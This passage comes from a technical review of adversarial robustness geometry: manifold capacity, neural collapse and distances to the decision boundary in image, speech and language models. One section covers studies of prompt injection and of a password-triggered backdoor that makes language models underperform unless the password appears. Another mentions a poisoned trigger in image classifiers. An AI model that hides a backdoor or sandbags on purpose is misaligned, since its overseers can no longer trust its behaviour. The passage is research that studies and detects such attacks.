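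This control supports the finding but narrows its meaning. Random perturbations cause far fewer errors than attacks do, yet they produced largely the same differences between the networks. The width of an exemplar manifold therefore seems to reflect a network's general sensitivity to small changes. It may miss a single direction in which the network is unusually sensitive, even though one such direction is enough for an attack to succeed.

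### Noise produces a large cloud even without an attack

In a deterministic network, an image always produces the same activity, so its clean exemplar manifold is a point with a capacity of 2. In a noisy network, repeated presentations of one clean image form a cloud of points. The table shows the cloud's capacity and the number of dimensions each image uses up, just after the noise enters and in the last layer.

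| Network | Capacity after the noisy stage | Dimensions per image | Capacity in the last layer | Dimensions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic networks | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| VOneNet, Poisson-like noise | 0.13 | 7.6 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| VOneNet, Gaussian noise | 0.27 | 3.7 | 1.01 | 1.0 |

The noise initially makes the images hard to separate, but later layers remove most of this effect, probably because of training. A network that always has noise in its early responses can classify well only if its later layers learn to ignore much of it.

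To measure an attack's effect beyond that of the noise, Dapello and colleagues divided the capacity for perturbed versions of an image by the capacity for the clean image. A ratio of 1 means that the attack makes the images no harder to separate than the noise alone does. At low attack strengths, the ratio stayed nearly constant in the noisy networks but fell in the standard one. It isn't suitable for ranking noisy networks against deterministic ones, because their clean capacities differ. In the last layer, a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to a capacity of 1.8 in a deterministic network but only about 0.82 in the VOneNet with Poisson-like noise.

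The noise produces this pattern, not the cortex-like filters. A VOneNet trained and run without noise behaved like the standard ResNet50, and an ordinary ResNet50 with added noise behaved like the noisy VOneNets. Two more adversarially trained networks, one with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and one with an L2 budget of 3, resembled the original adversarially trained network. But networks with similar geometry were not equally robust. In earlier work, Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that noise gave less protection after ordinary convolutional filters than after the cortex-like ones.

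### Testing whether clean and attacked responses overlap

Dapello and colleagues proposed that noise protects a network by hiding small attacks. If an attacked image produces responses that a clean image could also have produced, the later layers can't treat the two differently. To test this, they collected two sets of responses for each image at the output of the noisy stage. One set came from the clean image and varied only because of the noise. The other came from perturbed versions of the image, with the noise still on.

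They then trained a linear support vector machine to separate the two clouds using 80% of the responses, and tested it on the other 20%. Overlap is the error rate on the test responses divided by the error rate expected from guessing, so it is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it makes no mistakes. With two clouds of equal size, guessing is wrong half the time, so a 10% error rate means an overlap of 0.2. The tests used 20 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 samples each and 10 ImageNet images with 5,000 samples each.

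The clouds overlapped more when the attacks were weak. As the attacks grew stronger, the clouds separated and accuracy fell. This fits the proposed explanation and accounts for why the noise protects only against weaker attacks, since noise can hide a small shift in the responses but not one much larger than the noise.

The test doesn't prove that weakly attacked responses are indistinguishable from clean ones. The later layers are nonlinear, so they might use differences that a linear classifier misses, such as a difference in shape between two clouds with the same centre. A support vector machine trained on a few thousand responses in 5,000 dimensions may also fail to find a small but real shift, and its errors would then overstate the overlap.

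The group also compared distances between points, which doesn't require a trained classifier. If two clouds coincide, the distance from a clean response to an attacked one should be typical of the distances within each cloud. By this measure, the location of the overlap depended on the type of noise. In a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise, the clouds overlapped more at high noise than at low noise, both at the noisy stage and in later layers. With Poisson-like noise, the two noise levels looked similar in the early and middle layers and differed clearly only in the late one.

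### More noise hides larger attacks but merges the classes

More noise should hide larger perturbations, but it also makes different classes harder to separate. Dapello and colleagues measured both effects in VOneNets trained on CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ from 0 to 10. The average activity at the noisy stage is about 0.42, so noise with σ = 1 is already more than twice the average activity.

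As the noise level σ increased, the support vector machine became less able to distinguish clean responses from attacked ones. Clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack peaked at an intermediate σ. At the noisy stage, the capacity of both class and exemplar manifolds fell. Their radius and dimension grew, while the correlation between their centres decreased. The loss of separability at this stage therefore came from larger manifolds, not from centres moving closer together.

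The best noise level thus balances hiding the attack against preserving the class, and it depends on the attack's size and the kind of noise. As Poisson-like noise increased, accuracy under attack rose and then levelled off instead of falling. This noise grows with a unit's activity, so quiet units stay relatively quiet, whereas strong Gaussian noise overwhelms them. Capacity still fell as Poisson-like noise increased, so a drop in capacity at the noisy stage doesn't by itself predict a drop in accuracy under attack.

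### The same measurements on speech

Dapello and colleagues repeated the experiments with networks that recognise which of 793 words a speaker says in the middle of a two-second clip. A model of the inner ear first converts the sound into a cochleagram, which records the energy in each frequency band over time. A ResNet50 then processes the cochleagram. One version of the network added Gaussian noise to the cochleagram, another was adversarially trained with perturbations to the sound wave of at most 0.001 in L∞ norm, and a third used neither method.

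The best noise level at this attack strength was σ = 0.125, which is close to the average value in the cochleagram. With this noise, the network was only slightly less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one. It took about 18 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with about 114 hours for adversarial training. Successful attacks on speech are often audible to people, unlike the imperceptible changes usually studied with images.

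The class manifolds for speech, built from 50 words, each spoken by 50 people, changed as those for images did. Attacks increased their width and centre correlation, with smaller changes in the more robust networks. The exemplar manifolds came from 100 clips with 50 samples each. With the noise on, the capacity for a clean clip rose from about 0.10 after the noisy stage to 0.81 in the last layer, again because later layers suppressed the noise. Small attacks barely changed the capacity from its clean value. In the adversarially trained speech network, the exemplar manifolds became insensitive to attack only in the last layer, so adversarial training doesn't always stabilise every layer as it did for images.

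The researchers also attacked a noise-trained speech network with its noise switched off. It was less robust than with the noise on but considerably more robust than the network trained without noise, and its exemplar manifolds resembled those of the adversarially trained network. Training with noise therefore seems to make later layers less sensitive to small changes, much as adversarial training does. Leaving the noise on during an attack adds further protection by making clean and attacked responses overlap. Because protection remained with the noise off, it can't have come only from random responses disrupting the attacker's gradient calculations.

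When attacking the networks to measure accuracy, the group averaged gradients over several noise samples at each step. They didn't do this when making the attacked images and sounds for the manifolds, which could have favoured the noisy networks in the geometric comparisons.

### Few capacity studies of newer robust networks

Few researchers have measured manifold capacity in robust networks since 2021. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* uses the same mean-field analysis, but also dates from 2021. Later work with GLUE, including the studies by Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues and Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, mostly concerns generalisation. The image-classifier experiments described above used networks from 2021 or earlier, and nobody appears to have used GLUE to compare the networks now at the top of RobustBench.

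Studies with simpler measures also find that adversarial training reduces how far attacks move images in feature space. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that, for every learning scheme tested, clean and attacked images produced very different activity in standard networks but similar activity in adversarially trained ones. Increasing this similarity also improved robustness, especially when done in layers near the end of the network.

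*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared several forms of adversarial training using 48 small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Three networks had standard training, and 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks and one of five perturbation budgets. The main measure was displacement, the average last-layer distance between a clean image and its attacked version, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. The paper also measured how often a clean image was among the ten clean images nearest to its attacked version.

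The researchers concluded that accuracy and geometry can rank defences in opposite orders. One group of networks lost the least accuracy under the attack used in its training, but had the largest displacement averaged over all three attacks. At the largest budget, the clean image was among the ten nearest points only 30% of the time.

The apparent conflict comes mainly from the choice of attacks. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full budget. The attack used to train this group, which the paper labels ℓ∞, instead scales the gradient so that only the pixel with the largest gradient moves that far. Both attacks stay within the same L∞ budget, but the scaled version is much weaker. At equal nominal budgets, a standard network lost 23 percentage points of accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and only 5.5 under the scaled attack. Under a common attack, the fast gradient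 sign method at the largest budget, accuracy and displacement put the networks in the same order:

| Training | Accuracy lost under attack (percentage points) | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Adversarial, scaled gradient | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Adversarial, fast gradient sign | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues found that the average displacement was no larger in adversarially trained networks than in standard networks for all 45 combinations of attack, budget and training method. This agrees with the finding that adversarially trained image classifiers have smaller exemplar manifolds. However, the study covered only small networks and single-step attacks. Its main distances also come from a three-dimensional embedding that deliberately links each clean image to its attacked version, so they don't directly measure displacement in feature space.

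### Language models: the condition number of the Jacobian

Recent studies of language models measure geometry under attack in other ways. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of manifold capacity on such models as at an early stage, and applies the measure to the steps of a model's reasoning, not to attacks.

Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, then studied the Jacobians of individual layers. A layer turns a small ball of inputs into an approximate ellipsoid, and the singular values of its Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches the ball along the ellipsoid's axes. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by a low one. It is 1 if the layer stretches all directions equally, and high if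 it stretches some far more than others.

In the last layer, the average condition number was 20.2 for clean sentences and 38.5 for sentences altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with others of similar meaning. The condition number separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.907. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sentence has a higher condition number than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means no separation. Two other attacks, one of which changes characters instead of words, gave AUCs of 0.859 and 0.847. In layers 1 to 9, the AUCs stayed close to 0.5.

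The effect was almost absent in the same model without fine-tuning, where the last-layer AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.55. Sapenov and Sapenov infer that fine-tuning creates the pattern when it builds the decision boundary, and that all successful attacks show it because they must cross this boundary. If so, unaltered sentences near the boundary should also have high condition numbers. Comparing attacked sentences with ordinary clean ones can't show whether the measure detects attacks or just borderline cases.

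The published abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* instead reports that attacked sentences have lower condition numbers in early layers, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.75. The presentation slides, which contain the figures above, report no effect in those layers and higher condition numbers in the last layer. The slides probably rest on more data. They list 1,000 sentences per attack, and an AUC of 0.59 would be clearly significant with that many, but the abstract gives it a p-value of 0.29. Still, the contradiction makes the finding less secure.

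A condition number also differs from the stretch factor. Multiplying every entry of a layer's Jacobian by ten makes the layer amplify changes ten times as much but leaves its condition number the same, so a low condition number doesn't imply robustness. The study compares clean sentences with attacked ones, and a fine-tuned model with one that wasn't fine-tuned, but it doesn't include a model with a defence.

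### Language models: persistent homology

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points by tracking how the points connect as a distance threshold increases. The method links any two points closer than the threshold and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all linked to one another. At a threshold of zero, every point is a separate component. As the threshold rises, components merge, and chains of links may enclose holes that later disappear when triangles cover them.

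The method records each component and each loop as a bar that runs from the threshold at which it appears to the one at which it vanishes. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides appear at a threshold of 1, joining the four components into one and creating a loop. At about 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square, so the loop's bar runs from 1 to about 1.41. A cloud with many short-lived loops has varied small-scale structure, while long bars indicate large holes.

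Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this method to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each point in their clouds was one layer's activity at the last token of a prompt. They compared ordinary prompts with prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model retrieves. They also studied a backdoor in two models, which they fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and compared activity with and without the password. Neither attack is a small change of bounded size, so there is no equivalent of ε.

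Adversarial inputs generally produced clouds whose points were further apart, with fewer loops that formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", meaning that the structure is simpler even though the points are more spread out. Exceptions included the largest model, in which the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others.

A simple classifier used summaries of the bars to distinguish clean from adversarial clouds with perfect accuracy. Each cloud contained 4,096 prompts, so this doesn't mean that the classifier could identify every malicious prompt. In Mistral 7B, one of the models, the best linear classifier of single prompts reached at least 99.5% accuracy in every layer tested. Persistent homology is therefore more useful here for describing how the clouds differ than for detecting attacks.

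Another measurement casts doubt on whether the change reflects a successful attack. For each prompt, the group compared how much its nearest neighbours in activity space varied outside their main direction with how much they varied along it. In the middle layers, activity was spread over more directions than for clean prompts, whether the model followed the injected instruction or ignored it. When the model refused, activity was less spread out. The spread may therefore reflect how the model processes the additional text, regardless of whether it obeys.

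*The Shape of Vulnerability* (2026) reports related differences in attention maps, which describe how strongly each token in a text draws on the others. In models including BERT and RoBERTa, adversarial inputs changed the loops and enclosed hollows in these maps. Like Fay and colleagues, the paper compares adversarial with clean inputs, not defended with undefended models, so neither study can show whether making a language model more robust would remove the geometric change.

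*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) compares how adversarial training, a defence, affects vision models, encoder language models such as BERT, and decoder language models, which generate text. Vision models gain robustness but generalise less well. Encoder models gain little robustness and lose little generalisation, and decoder models become more robust when the training perturbs activity in several layers. The proposed explanation is that these differences depend on intrinsic dimension, the number of directions needed to describe how the data vary, and on whether adversarial examples lie on or off the manifold of natural data. According to this account, examples off the manifold improve robustness, so the same training procedure can have different effects in models whose activity has a different geometry.

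## Neural collapse: class centres and spread in standard and robust networks

When a classifier trains for a long time, the manifold of each class of training images often shrinks towards a point, and these points end up equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called this neural collapse and reported that networks become harder to attack while it happens. Later experiments found standard networks that collapse and are still easy to attack, and robust networks that don't collapse, so measuring collapse in the last layer isn't enough to judge a defence.

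### The four parts of collapse and their measures

Take C classes with equally many training images. Let μᵢ be the centre of class i, which is the average last-layer activity over its training images. Let μ_G be the average of all the centres, and let mᵢ = μᵢ − μ_G. If training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly, four things tend to happen together:

1. The spread within each class vanishes: h(x) → μᵢ for every training image x of class i.
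2. The centres become equally long and equally far apart in angle: ‖mᵢ‖ → r for every class, and cos(mᵢ, mⱼ) → −1/(C − 1) for every pair.
3. The readout weights align with the centres: wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ → mᵢ/‖mᵢ‖.
4. The network picks the class with the nearest centre: the class with the largest wᵢ · h + bᵢ is the one with the smallest ‖h − μᵢ‖.

If the vectors mᵢ all have length r and every pair has the same cosine q, the squared length of their sum is Cr² + C(C − 1)r²q. The vectors add up to zero, so q = −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, 96.4° for ten and 90.6° for a hundred, and no arrangement gives every pair a wider angle. The centres are then the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions.

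Papyan and colleagues measure the first part with

spread = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W is the average covariance of the activity around its class centre, and Σ_B is the covariance of the centres around μ_G. The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The measure doesn't change if we rescale all the features, and it ignores variation in directions where the centres don't differ. A low value alone doesn't prove collapse. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, counts a network as collapsed only if measures of all four parts approach zero, and *CÆNL* (2026) warns that a ratio of spreads can't verify the angles or the alignment of the readout.

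The last two parts follow from the first two if the readout is optimal for the features, in the sense of either least squares or the largest margin. Papyan and colleagues prove that its weights are then proportional to the centres, so the score of class i is a constant plus a multiple of mᵢ · (h − μ_G). The squared distance to the centre is

‖h − μᵢ‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2mᵢ · (h − μ_G) + ‖mᵢ‖²

The first and last terms are the same for every class, the last because the centres have equal lengths. The class with the nearest centre therefore has the highest score.

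The decision boundary between two classes runs halfway between their centres, at a distance of r√(C / (2(C − 1))) from each, or about 0.75r for ten classes. This is the largest margin in feature space that all pairs of classes can have at once if no centre vector is longer than r. In the mean-field theory, the collapsed network's class manifolds have a radius of zero and reach the maximum capacity of 2.

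### The claim that collapse improves robustness

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted class. They ran it on 100 test images per network and divided the L2 length of each change by the length of the image. Between the first epoch with no or almost no training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 across the 21 combinations of network and dataset, so an attacker typically needed an extra change of about 2.5% of the image's length. The mean rise was 0.2452, nearly ten times the median, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest.

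Two theoretical arguments led the group to expect this. If Gaussian noise disturbs the last-layer features, a simplex of centres gives the lowest error rate as the noise becomes small. The simplex also has equal singular values in all its directions, so a linear map with this structure amplifies noise equally in each of them. Both arguments are sound, but they concern disturbances to the features, whereas an attacker changes the input.

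The measurements have a different weakness, which is that other properties of the networks were also changing while collapse and robustness increased. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) describes networks that become robust to PGD long after their test accuracy has settled. In one experiment, robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and almost caught up with clean accuracy after 200,000. As this "delayed robustness" appeared, the number of linear cells around the data fell. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small network trained on MNIST. *GrokAlign* (2025) attributes the late rise to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which at this stage favours a smaller Jacobian. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay, so the fall in the stretch factor, rather than the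 collapse that happened alongside it, may have made their networks harder to attack.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) tries to connect the two more directly. It argues that if the activity hardly varies within a class, the network's function must be flat around the data points, and that this flatness protects against attack. The paper proves the second step by showing that a small enough total variation within an ε-ball rules out adversarial examples there. The first step doesn't follow, because low variance across the training images only constrains the activity at those images, and the function may still be steep between them.

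### Standard networks: the structure survives noise but not attacks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the claim in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* by applying the four measures to attacked images. They trained a VGG (a plain convolutional network) and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained each network for 400 epochs, long enough to fit every training image, and repeated each run three times. The main attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

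The control was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, added to every input value. Its L2 norm is about the same as that of the largest attack within the budget, so a difference between their effects can't come from the noise being smaller.

On clean training images, the standard networks showed neural collapse, as expected. Noise barely changed the measures, so the plots omit its curves. When the attacked images were grouped by their true labels, the classes were no longer compact and their centres no longer formed a simplex. Weaker attacks did proportionally less damage.

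Grouping attacked images by their true labels hides where individual images go, because an untargeted attack scatters one class over several others. Su and colleagues therefore regrouped the attacked images by the label the network gave them. The centres of these groups lay in nearly the same directions as the clean centres of the predicted classes, although their lengths differed. The paper calls this "cluster leaping". The activity for an attacked cat image, for instance, lands in the direction of the dog centre instead of stopping just past the boundary.

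Untargeted attacks produce groups of very unequal size, so the team also ran targeted attacks that pushed the images in each class towards the next class in a circular order. Every attack succeeded, so all classes kept the same number of images. The group centres had the equal angles of a simplex and aligned with the readout weights, but their lengths varied and some spread remained within the groups. The attacks moved the activity across roughly the whole gap between two centres, although people would barely notice the changes to the images.

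Part of this leap comes from the attack method. PGD keeps raising the loss for all ten steps, even if the image crosses the boundary after two, whereas an attack such as DeepFool is designed to stop as soon as the label changes. The experiment shows that a small perturbation can reach points near a wrong centre, but a minimal attack needn't go that far.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) examines networks whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that a trigger in an image produces the attacker's chosen label. It found that adding the trigger to CIFAR-10 images from every class moved them to a compact region near the centre of the class with that label.

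These results don't contradict the DeepFool measurements, because the distance to the nearest adversarial example can grow during training and still be much smaller than the attack budget. At a batch size of 128, 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 is about 156,000 training steps, close to the 200,000 after which delayed robustness was almost complete in the other experiment. But PGD at 8/255 still reduced the accuracy of these collapsed networks to zero.

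### Adversarial training: one simplex for clean and attacked images

Su and colleagues then trained the same architectures adversarially until they classified every attacked training image correctly. The representations of both clean and attacked images collapsed, and the angles between the clean and attacked class centres shrank to zero, so the two simplices formed by these centres coincided. The attacked images remained more spread out around the shared centres than the clean ones. A classifier that picks the nearest centre was also robust to the attacks on the training images.

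The angle between clean and attacked centres first grew and then fell during training. At the start, the network hardly separates the classes, so an attack can't move an image far from its own class centre. As clean clusters form, attacks start moving images from one cluster to another. Training pulls the attacked images back only later.

This agrees with the smaller exemplar manifolds that Dapello and colleagues found after adversarial training. But collapse on attacked images may be a by-product of fitting them, since networks commonly collapse on whatever data they fit for long enough. A standard network is not trained on attacked images, so nothing in its training pulled them towards their class centres.

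### TRADES: robustness without collapse

TRADES doesn't produce this structure. Su and colleagues trained networks with β = 6 until both terms of the loss were close to zero, so these networks fitted their data as thoroughly as the others. The spread measure, which is larger when there is less collapse, was still about ten times larger than after adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images. The centres didn't approach a simplex either, even long after the training error reached zero. The result was the same on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and with L2 attacks.

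The vision transformer with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also trained with TRADES, so TRADES is not a weak defence, although nobody appears to have measured collapse in that network. The counterexample shows that a network can be robust without its class centres forming a simplex and without the extreme compactness that adversarial training produces. It doesn't show whether a network can be robust with class manifolds of any width, because a spread ten times larger than a very small one may still be small.

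### Why collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary

An invented example with a single input value shows how collapse and robustness come apart. Class A covers the range from 0 to 0.4 and class B the range from 0.6 to 1, with inputs spread evenly over both. Three networks have one feature each:

| Feature h(x) | Decision boundary | Spread measure | Smallest distance from an input to the boundary |
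|---|---|---|---|
| −1 below 0.5, +1 above | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −1 below 0.41, +1 above | 0.41 | 0 | 0.01 |
| x itself | 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.1 |

The first two networks respond identically to every input in the two classes, and both are fully collapsed. But an attacker can fool the second with a change one tenth the size needed to fool the first, because the second network's feature changes abruptly right beside class A. The third network hasn't collapsed at all and is as robust as the first.

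Neural collapse, like capacity, constrains the features only at the data points. Su and colleagues' standard networks resemble the second network in the table, and their TRADES-trained networks resemble the third.

The most common theory of why collapse happens, the "unconstrained features" model, which Kothapalli reviews, also leaves out the input and the function h. It treats the last-layer activity for each training image as a free variable that the optimiser can set to any value. This simplification makes the mathematics tractable, and the optimum is a simplex of fully collapsed classes. Su and colleagues observe that such a model doesn't seem able to describe perturbations of the data.

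### Early layers of standard networks

Su and colleagues also measured collapse at successive depths. The spread of clean images fell steadily from layer to layer, but more slowly in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. In standard networks, attacked images were as compact as clean ones in the early layers and differed from them only in later layers, much as the exemplar manifolds of these networks widened with depth.

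To test whether the early layers still encode an attacked image's correct class, the group computed class centres in those layers from clean training images and assigned each attacked image to the nearest centre. This method classified about 40% of attacked images correctly in both the training and test sets, although the full network misclassified all of them. Nearest-centre classifiers built from the layers of an adversarially trained network were less accurate.

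The paper cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and each network did face attacks made with its own gradients. The 40% also isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because PGD targeted the whole network, not the classifier in its early layers. An attack aimed at that classifier would probably lower the figure considerably. The experiment still shows that a perturbation that ruins the last layer changes early activity only slightly, and that later layers amplify the change.

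### Weaker collapse on test images and harder tasks

All of the collapse described so far occurs on training images. On test images, Su and colleagues found incomplete collapse in standard networks and even less in adversarially trained ones. Robust accuracy on test images was below 40%, although the same networks' attacked training images had collapsed almost perfectly. Late in adversarial training, robust test accuracy rose while the test centres moved further from a simplex, the opposite of what the original claim predicts.

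The group that discovered neural collapse was more optimistic about new data. In AIhub's interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the group said it also saw collapse on test images, "but at a much slower rate", and hoped to use it to predict adversarial robustness.

The degree of collapse varies, even on training images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the spread measure in the original 2020 results is around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the measure in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and in BERT on two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the optimiser also affects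 collapse. Many networks in practical use have probably never collapsed, so a comparison of robust and standard networks should report the degree of collapse in each.

### Later findings: a smaller simplex and shared features

Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, confirm that a simplex forms under adversarial training and find that it is smaller than in standard networks and shrinks further as the training perturbation budget grows. They observe this across many models and datasets and derive it theoretically.

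Cosines don't depend on length, so they don't change with such shrinkage. The spread measure reflects it only indirectly. If the simplex halves in size and the absolute spread within classes stays the same, the measure quadruples.

A smaller simplex also means smaller margins in feature space, so these networks become more robust as their feature margins shrink. This would make sense if adversarial training lowers the stretch factor more than it lowers the feature margin, as in the comparison of two invented networks at the start, but it would be puzzling if robustness came from well-separated centres. The simplex's absolute size is still a poor basis for comparing networks, because it depends on the arbitrary scale of the features.

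Designers of new defences disagree about how to arrange the class centres. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, imposes equal angles between them. *CCAR* (2026) argues against the simplex because it spreads information about every class over all dimensions. Its penalty gives each class its own block of features, and the nearly inactive features outside the block are meant to absorb perturbations.

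Full collapse could also do harm. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that features shared by several classes are typically useful for robust classification. Under full collapse, all cat images have the same last-layer features, and the class centres form an exact simplex, so cats are as far from dogs as from trucks. The last layer then holds no information about which classes resemble each other. If robust networks benefit from shared features, training them to full collapse would remove some of that benefit. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and testing it would require an experiment that varies collapse while keeping the defence fixed.

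"Feature compression" describes which directions of the input a network responds to, whereas neural collapse describes how its responses to the training images cluster, and a network can have either one without the other. In *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues argue that a network which bases its decision on a few compressed features is fragile because an attacker has to disturb only those features. The fuller version, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, shows that with d input dimensions, the smallest successful perturbation can be as little as 1/√d of what an optimal classifier would require, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR image.

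## Distance from an input to the decision boundary, and in how many directions it is short

Unlike capacity and neural collapse, the distance from an image to the decision boundary can be measured directly in input space. The boundary may be close in only one direction or in dozens, and a single distance cannot distinguish these cases.

### Searching for the nearest boundary point

The first-order formula for the margin is reliable only close to the image. In a piecewise linear network, one could in principle compute the exact margin by finding the nearest boundary point in every linear region. This is easy for any one region, but there are far too many regions to check.

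Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the shortest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label. They minimised c‖r‖ plus the loss for that label at x + r, and adjusted the constant c to trade length against success. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a deep network's loss has many local minima, so the search may end in one that isn't the lowest.

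Any distance found this way is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, because a straight line from a correctly classified image to a misclassified one must cross the boundary somewhere. Showing that no boundary point is closer than the distance found requires a proof.

A poor search for the decision boundary overestimates its distance and makes a network look safer than it is. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared an undefended MNIST network with one that had an early form of adversarial training. In the direction of an attack, the undefended network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.63 apart. The researchers concluded that the defence had mainly damaged the gradients that attackers follow and left the boundary in roughly the same place.

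### A method for finding many short directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, extended the search from one direction to many:

1. Find a short perturbation δ₁ that makes the network misclassify the image x. The optimiser minimises 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖, where L is the loss for the correct class. The first term favours clear errors and the second favours short perturbations. A binary search sets the weight κ, and all pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.
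2. Find a second perturbation δ₂ in the same way, but require it to be orthogonal to δ₁.
3. Continue until there are 50 perturbations, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones.
4. Take the subspace that the first n perturbations span, and draw 100 random directions within it, with every direction equally likely.
5. Locate the boundary along each random direction by binary search. Start with an interval that has the correct class at one end and a wrong class at the other, test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still differ, and repeat.

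The greedy procedure fixes each direction before looking for the next, so a different first choice might have led to shorter lengths overall. Because each length is an upper bound, the number of directions found within a given length is a lower bound on the number that exist. The binary search has a similar limitation, since the crossing it finds may not be the first.

Requiring the directions to be orthogonal makes the test demanding. If the boundary near an image were a single flat surface, the shortest perturbation would be perpendicular to it, every later direction would run parallel to it, and the search would fail at the second step. With ten classes there can be nine such surfaces, one for each wrong class, so an exact search would find at most nine directions unless the boundary bends.

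The group applied the method to standard and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16. The adversarial training used an L2 budget of 0.5. The test set was 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. The ResNets came from a 2019 software library and the WideResNets from a 2020 paper, so none of the four was trained on the synthetic images used to reach today's highest robust accuracies.

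### Distances in standard and robust networks

In both ResNet-50s, the search found 50 directions for each of the 100 images. The group stopped the search at 50, so that number is not an estimate of how many short directions exist in the 3,072-dimensional input space.

Paiton and colleagues list accuracies at several perturbation lengths for the first ten directions. Dividing each by the accuracy on clean images gives the number of the 100 images that the network misclassifies within that length:

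| Direction | Standard, within 0.1 | Standard, within 0.25 | Robust, within 0.5 | Robust, within 1 | Robust, within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 98 | 28 | 60 | 97 |
| 2nd | 34 | 95 | 7 | 40 | 94 |
| 5th | 17 | 92 | 4 | 28 | 85 |
| 10th | 12 | 89 | 4 | 19 | 81 |

Interpolating between these values gives a median distance to the boundary in the first direction of about 0.11 for the standard network and 0.84 for the robust one. In the tenth direction, the medians are about 0.17 and 1.5. Adversarial training moved the boundary roughly eight times farther from the inputs. In both networks, the median distance in the tenth direction is less than twice that in the first.

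The number of short directions therefore depends on what counts as short. Within a length of 0.5, the budget used in training, the standard network misclassifies every image in all ten directions. The robust network misclassifies 28 images in the first direction and 7 in the second. For most images, the search found no adversarial perturbation of this size against the robust network, and where it found one, it usually found no second at right angles to the first.

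*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) computed L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations for each image in a set and measured how many dimensions the whole collection occupied. The perturbations of a standard ResNet18 occupied a larger subspace than those of one trained with TRADES. So a standard network has more weak directions around one image, and they also seem to vary more from image to image.

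The distances keep growing beyond the tenth direction, but more and more slowly. According to Paiton and colleagues, the perturbations become visible at about the 20th direction in the robust network, and only beyond the 50th in the standard one. The length of a perturbation does not reliably indicate how different the image looks. A ship with a perturbation of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with one of length 1.2 is still clearly a horse.

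### Between the measured directions

Even if the boundary is close along each of fifty directions, it could be far away in the directions between them. To test this, the group measured the distance to the boundary along random directions in each subspace, then divided the largest of these distances by the largest distance along the axes, the perturbations that define the subspace. A ratio of 2 means that the boundary is up to twice as far away between the axes as along them.

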